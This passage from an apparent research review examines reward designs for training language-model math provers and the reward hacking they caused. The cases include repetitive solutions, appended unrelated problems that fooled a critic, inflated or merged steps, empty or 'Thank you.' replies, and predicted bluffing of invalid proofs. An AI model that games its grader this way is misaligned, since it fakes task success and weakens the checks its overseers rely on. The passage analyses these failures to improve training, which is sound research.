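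*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder exploit, observed in a prover trained on a mixture of final-answer and process rewards. At training step 361, some of the prover's long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach the right answer, so the answer checker gave them full marks. By step 365, training had collapsed. The team tried giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector, but the prover learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The process reward model could in principle have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no such solutions.

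A developer without reference answers might reward agreement instead, by treating the most common answer among several attempts as correct. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 16 attempts per problem. For 150 training steps, it worked about as well as using the true answers, but then the prover learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Paying for the verdict

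Rahman and colleagues also compared several ways of using a critic's judgments to train the same 7-billion-parameter prover. They trained the critic without reference answers. A larger model judged every step of each practice solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the step's label. A critic trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 when the labelling model was given the right answer. The researchers say the answer distracts the labeller, much as it swayed the critics that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

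In their simplest set-up, the critic judged each step in writing and then gave a verdict, which alone determined the reward. The prover soon learned to exploit this by attempting the given problem and then appending an unrelated one that it could solve, which the critic judged instead. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer was 204. The prover answered 2.5, then appended a problem that involved multiplying a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

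Format rules stopped this by allowing a reward only if a solution had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. The prover then averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 38% for a prover trained on the true final answers. Rewards assigned by coin flip left accuracy at its starting level of about 30%, so the gain came from the critic's judgments.

The critic's written reasons mattered even though the reward did not use them. The prover reached 33.5% accuracy when the critic gave only a verdict, and 34.0% when the critic marked each step without explanation. Looking for where a solution fails can therefore improve a verdict reward, but in this experiment it did so only when the critic also explained its judgments.

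A verdict reward also favours bluffing in proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted about 27% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. If that model supplied the reward, an invalid proof from that set would earn about 0.27 on average, while honestly admitting failure would earn 0. The prover would earn even more by learning which kinds of invalid proof the critic accepts. This is inferred from the incentives, not observed, but it follows the same pattern as the appended problems.

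Verdicts also give no guidance on problems that the prover never solves. The training method that Rahman and colleagues used, GRPO, compares solutions within a group:

relative score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes solutions with a positive relative score more likely. If all 16 attempts at a theorem fail, they all get a reward of 0, so none scores higher than the others and the prover learns nothing from them. This is why rewarding partial progress is attractive.

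### Paying for the share of correct steps

One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tried was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A failed solution with one bad step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 if it has five steps and 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 if it has twenty. The prover can earn the extra 0.06 by splitting sound steps, without fixing anything. This is small compared with the 1 that a correct solution earns, but GRPO magnifies small differences when no attempt succeeds. If eight of the 16 attempts earn 0.32 and the other eight earn 0.38, the average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the relative scores are −1 and +1. A group with eight wrong and eight right solutions would have the same relative scores under a verdict reward. GRPO therefore pushes the prover towards longer solutions as strongly as it would push it towards correct ones.

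Rahman and colleagues observed the result, which they call step inflation. Rewards and the average number of steps rose together during training. In their example, a problem about the number bases b in which 17 divides 97, the prover's solution used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 by training step 270. The longer solution converts the numbers to base ten in nine steps instead of two.

Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. The longer one also contains a harmless error: it lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it. If the critic detects this error, the penalty is 0.4 × 1/39 ≈ 0.010. The penalty for the same error in a 19-step solution would be about twice as large. Smaller steps therefore reduce the penalty for harmless errors as well as for fatal ones.

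Another formula led to the opposite exploit. It gave each correct step in a solution of K steps a reward of 1/K, and each wrong step −1/K. Training then subtracted the average step reward across all the solutions in the group, and credited each step with the total of what remained from that step onwards. Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten:

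| Solution | Reward per step | After subtracting the average (2/11 ≈ 0.18) | Credit for the opening step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ten steps | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.82 |

This calculation leaves out the final division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs. Both solutions are correct, but training would make the opening of the ten-step solution less likely. As expected, the prover learned to put its entire solution into one step, which reduced the process reward to a verdict on the whole solution.

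Rahman and colleagues got their best result with a method they call Selective Advantage, which uses the step judgments differently. The verdict alone determines each solution's relative score. A positive score is applied only to the steps the critic marks correct, and a negative score only to the steps it marks wrong. In a group with some valid proofs, a failed proof like the one about n³ − n would have a negative score. If the critic marked steps 2 and 3 wrong, training would make those two steps less likely and leave the other four alone.

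| How the critic's judgments enter the reward | Average accuracy on three test sets |
|---|---|
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% |
| Verdict plus steps, each worth 1/K | 41.2% |
| Verdict alone | 41.1% |
| Verdict plus the share of correct steps | lowest of the four |

Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, so differences of two or three percentage points are weak evidence. The ranking still fits the incentives, because under Selective Advantage, adding correct steps cannot turn a failed solution's negative score into a positive one.

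With Selective Advantage and no penalty for extra steps, solutions grew longer throughout training. The critic missed most errors in very long solutions. As a result, few steps lost their share of the credit, and the selection had little effect.

### Paying for progress before the first error

Exact localization suggests a reward equal to the fraction of steps before the first error. This reward would not be affected by disputes over inherited errors, because nothing after the first mistake can add to it. But a prover could raise it in at least three ways without doing better mathematics:

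- **Splitting sound steps.** Dividing two good steps into ten raises the reward from 2/5 to 10/13.
- **Stopping early.** If the same five-step solution ends immediately after its error in step 3, the reward rises from 2/5 to 2/3.
- **Moving safe statements forward.** The proof about n³ − n has one sound step before its first error, so it earns 1/6. Moving step 5, the general fact about divisibility by 3, ahead of step 2 doubles that to 2/6.

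Measuring progress by the length of the text would make splitting pointless. *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (Tchuindjo and Khattab, 2026) uses such a measure to test how precisely models can estimate where a solution goes wrong, not to train a prover. It adds the length of the text before the wrong step to half the length of the wrong step, divides by the total length and multiplies by 10. If all five steps have 100 characters and step 3 is wrong, the score is 10 × 250/500 = 5. As a reward, this score would favour wordiness, because stretching the two sound steps to 500 characters each would raise it to 10 × 1,050/1,300 ≈ 8.1.

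These exploits are predictions from the formulas. Kim and Yun trained provers on a related reward in which Lean locates the error. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the first error and everything after it get −0.10. They call this rule first-error propagation. Because sound tactics in a failed proof still get a negative reward, adding more of them does not increase the total reward.

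The prover makes four attempts at each theorem. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get a reward of −0.05, and tactics from the error onwards get −0.10. Training subtracts the share of successful attempts from the tactic rewards and adds the result to the usual relative score for the whole proof. If one of the four attempts succeeds, the tactic part becomes −0.30 before the error and −0.35 from the error onwards, so the position of the error makes little difference. It matters more when all four attempts fail, because the relative scores are then all 0 and the tactic rewards are the only signal.

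Kim and Yun tested the method on MiniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics. The table gives the share of problems that one prover solved within 64 attempts:

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
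| Both, without first-error propagation | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Both, with first-error propagation | 59.2% | 19.0% |

With 64 attempts, the full method raised the MiniF2F score by 2.5 percentage points, or about six of its 244 problems, but left the ProofNet score flat. About half of the MiniF2F gain came from the whole-proof reward. With 32 attempts, the full method also raised the ProofNet score, from 17.2% to 18.6%. Proof length stayed stable during training, so there was no sign of the prover padding its proofs or collapsing into very short ones.

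One objection to the rule is that steps after an error can still be correct. In the formal proof that 24 divides n³ − n, the tactic for divisibility by 3 may be sound even if the tactic for divisibility by 8 fails, but it gets −0.10 because it comes after the failed one. The rule thus teaches the prover to avoid a correct step because of where it appears in the proof.

Kim and Yun acknowledge that Lean parses a proof as a tree, but reply that a language model writes in order, so everything after the error continues from an invalid text. That explains why a later tactic may be unreliable, but it doesn't make a tactic wrong if it doesn't depend on the error. Removing the rule lowered the scores by 1.0 point on MiniF2F and 0.7 on ProofNet, a difference of only a few problems on each. Kim and Yun did not test a version that penalised only the tactics that depend on the error.

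The rule also misses bad decisions that cause no immediate error. In one failed proof about an unknown function f, the prover substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, which failed because it cannot reason about an unknown function. The rule gave the `omega` call the larger penalty and the nine pointless substitutions before it the smaller one.

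Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, also tried to build a structured reward from Lean's feedback but report no favourable results. They instead used a simple pass-or-fail reward, plus a small one for the right format. Although this reward did not include error locations, the prover still benefited from them because it could read Lean's messages and rewrite its proof before submitting it. With 128 attempts per problem, the full training method raised the MiniF2F scores of two existing provers by 3.2 and 2.0 percentage points.

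### Crediting the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Cheng and colleagues argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process rewards. Their alternative is to let the worst step determine the credit. If step w has the lowest score, then

- every step up to and including w gets the score of step w
- every step after w gets 0

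Suppose a solution opens with three sensible remarks about how to approach the problem, makes a mistake in step 4 and ends with a mediocre step:

| Step | Critic's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the sum, the opening remarks get a large positive credit even though the solution fails, and adding more remarks raises that credit. With worst-step credit, adding remarks changes nothing. Training uses a smooth version of this rule that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

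The exploit that the sum encourages did appear. Provers learned to write only the opening remarks and never solve the problem. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five test sets had fallen to around 30%, well below the 39.5% that the prover had scored before training. With worst-step credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on five test sets |
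|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Final answer | 48.3% |
| Worst step | 48.3% |
| Worst step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The published average for worst-step credit is 49.3%, but the five individual scores average 48.3%, the same as for final answers. Process rewards did reach a given accuracy on one of the test sets after about 30% as many training steps. The gain from adding some final answers is less certain than it looks in the table, because about nine-tenths of it came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Two other base models also did best with the combined rewards, though by smaller margins.

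Worst-step credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The prover had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. These replies scored well because they contained no mathematical error and the critic scored each step without information about whether more would follow. The accuracy figures do not reflect this decline because they come from the best version of each prover saved during training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this hacking, because an empty reply cannot have the right answer.

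Changing how training calculated the average for comparison caused another exploit. The new calculation penalised solutions with more steps, and the prover learned to write everything as one enormous step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same behaviour under a different formula, so the number of steps seems easy to exploit whenever the prover controls it and the reward depends on it.

If a critic scores every sound step 1 and every faulty step 0, the lowest score gives the same reward as the verdict, because the minimum of the values 1 − eᵢ is 1 − V. The position of the worst step can still determine which steps get credit or blame, as in Selective Advantage, but the result then depends on how the critic ranks errors. In the proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter, a critic might score the harmless sign mismatch in step 5 lower than the missing existence argument in step 9. Steps 1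 to 5 would then get the blame, and step 9 would get none.

### Whether outcomes can replace judgments of steps

In principle, a developer may be able to work out the value of each step from outcomes alone. Suppose a solution with steps A and B receives a total reward of 0.3, one with A and C receives 0.5, and one with B and C receives 0.6. If each total is the sum of its steps' values, then A is worth 0.1, B 0.2 and C 0.4.

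Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result of this kind. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals. For N solutions of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a new prover is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ N)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions considered, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new prover does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new prover takes a given step in a given situation and how often that happens in the data. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The researchers conclude from this that outcome rewards need not be fundamentally harder to learn from, and that any gap in experiments probably comes from the training methods.

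The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. A verdict on a proof isn't a sum, because a second fatal error doesn't make the proof any more invalid. Giving the last step the entire verdict and every other step 0 would satisfy the assumption. But whether the last step deserves a 1 depends on all the text before it, so C would have to compare how likely the old and new provers are to write a complete proof. If the new prover is twice as likely as the old one to write each step of a 20-step proof, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole proof. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie make a similar point about language models that treat all the text so far as the current situation. The bound is therefore much weaker for proofs than for tasks in which many different histories lead to the same situation.

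Rollouts estimate a prover's chance of success from a given point, and the advantage of a step is the chance after it minus the chance before it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that using advantages as step rewards leaves the best possible strategy unchanged, whichever prover supplies the rollouts. Using the chance of success itself as the reward can favour a worse strategy. For example, if a prover with a 0.9 chance of success repeats its previous step, the chance stays at 0.9. A reward equal to the chance would give the prover another 0.9 for the repetition, while the advantage would give it 0. Exact advantages would therefore remove the incentive for step inflation. However, if rollouts succeed just as often after a false step as before it, the advantage of that step is 0, and the prover is not penalised for writing it.
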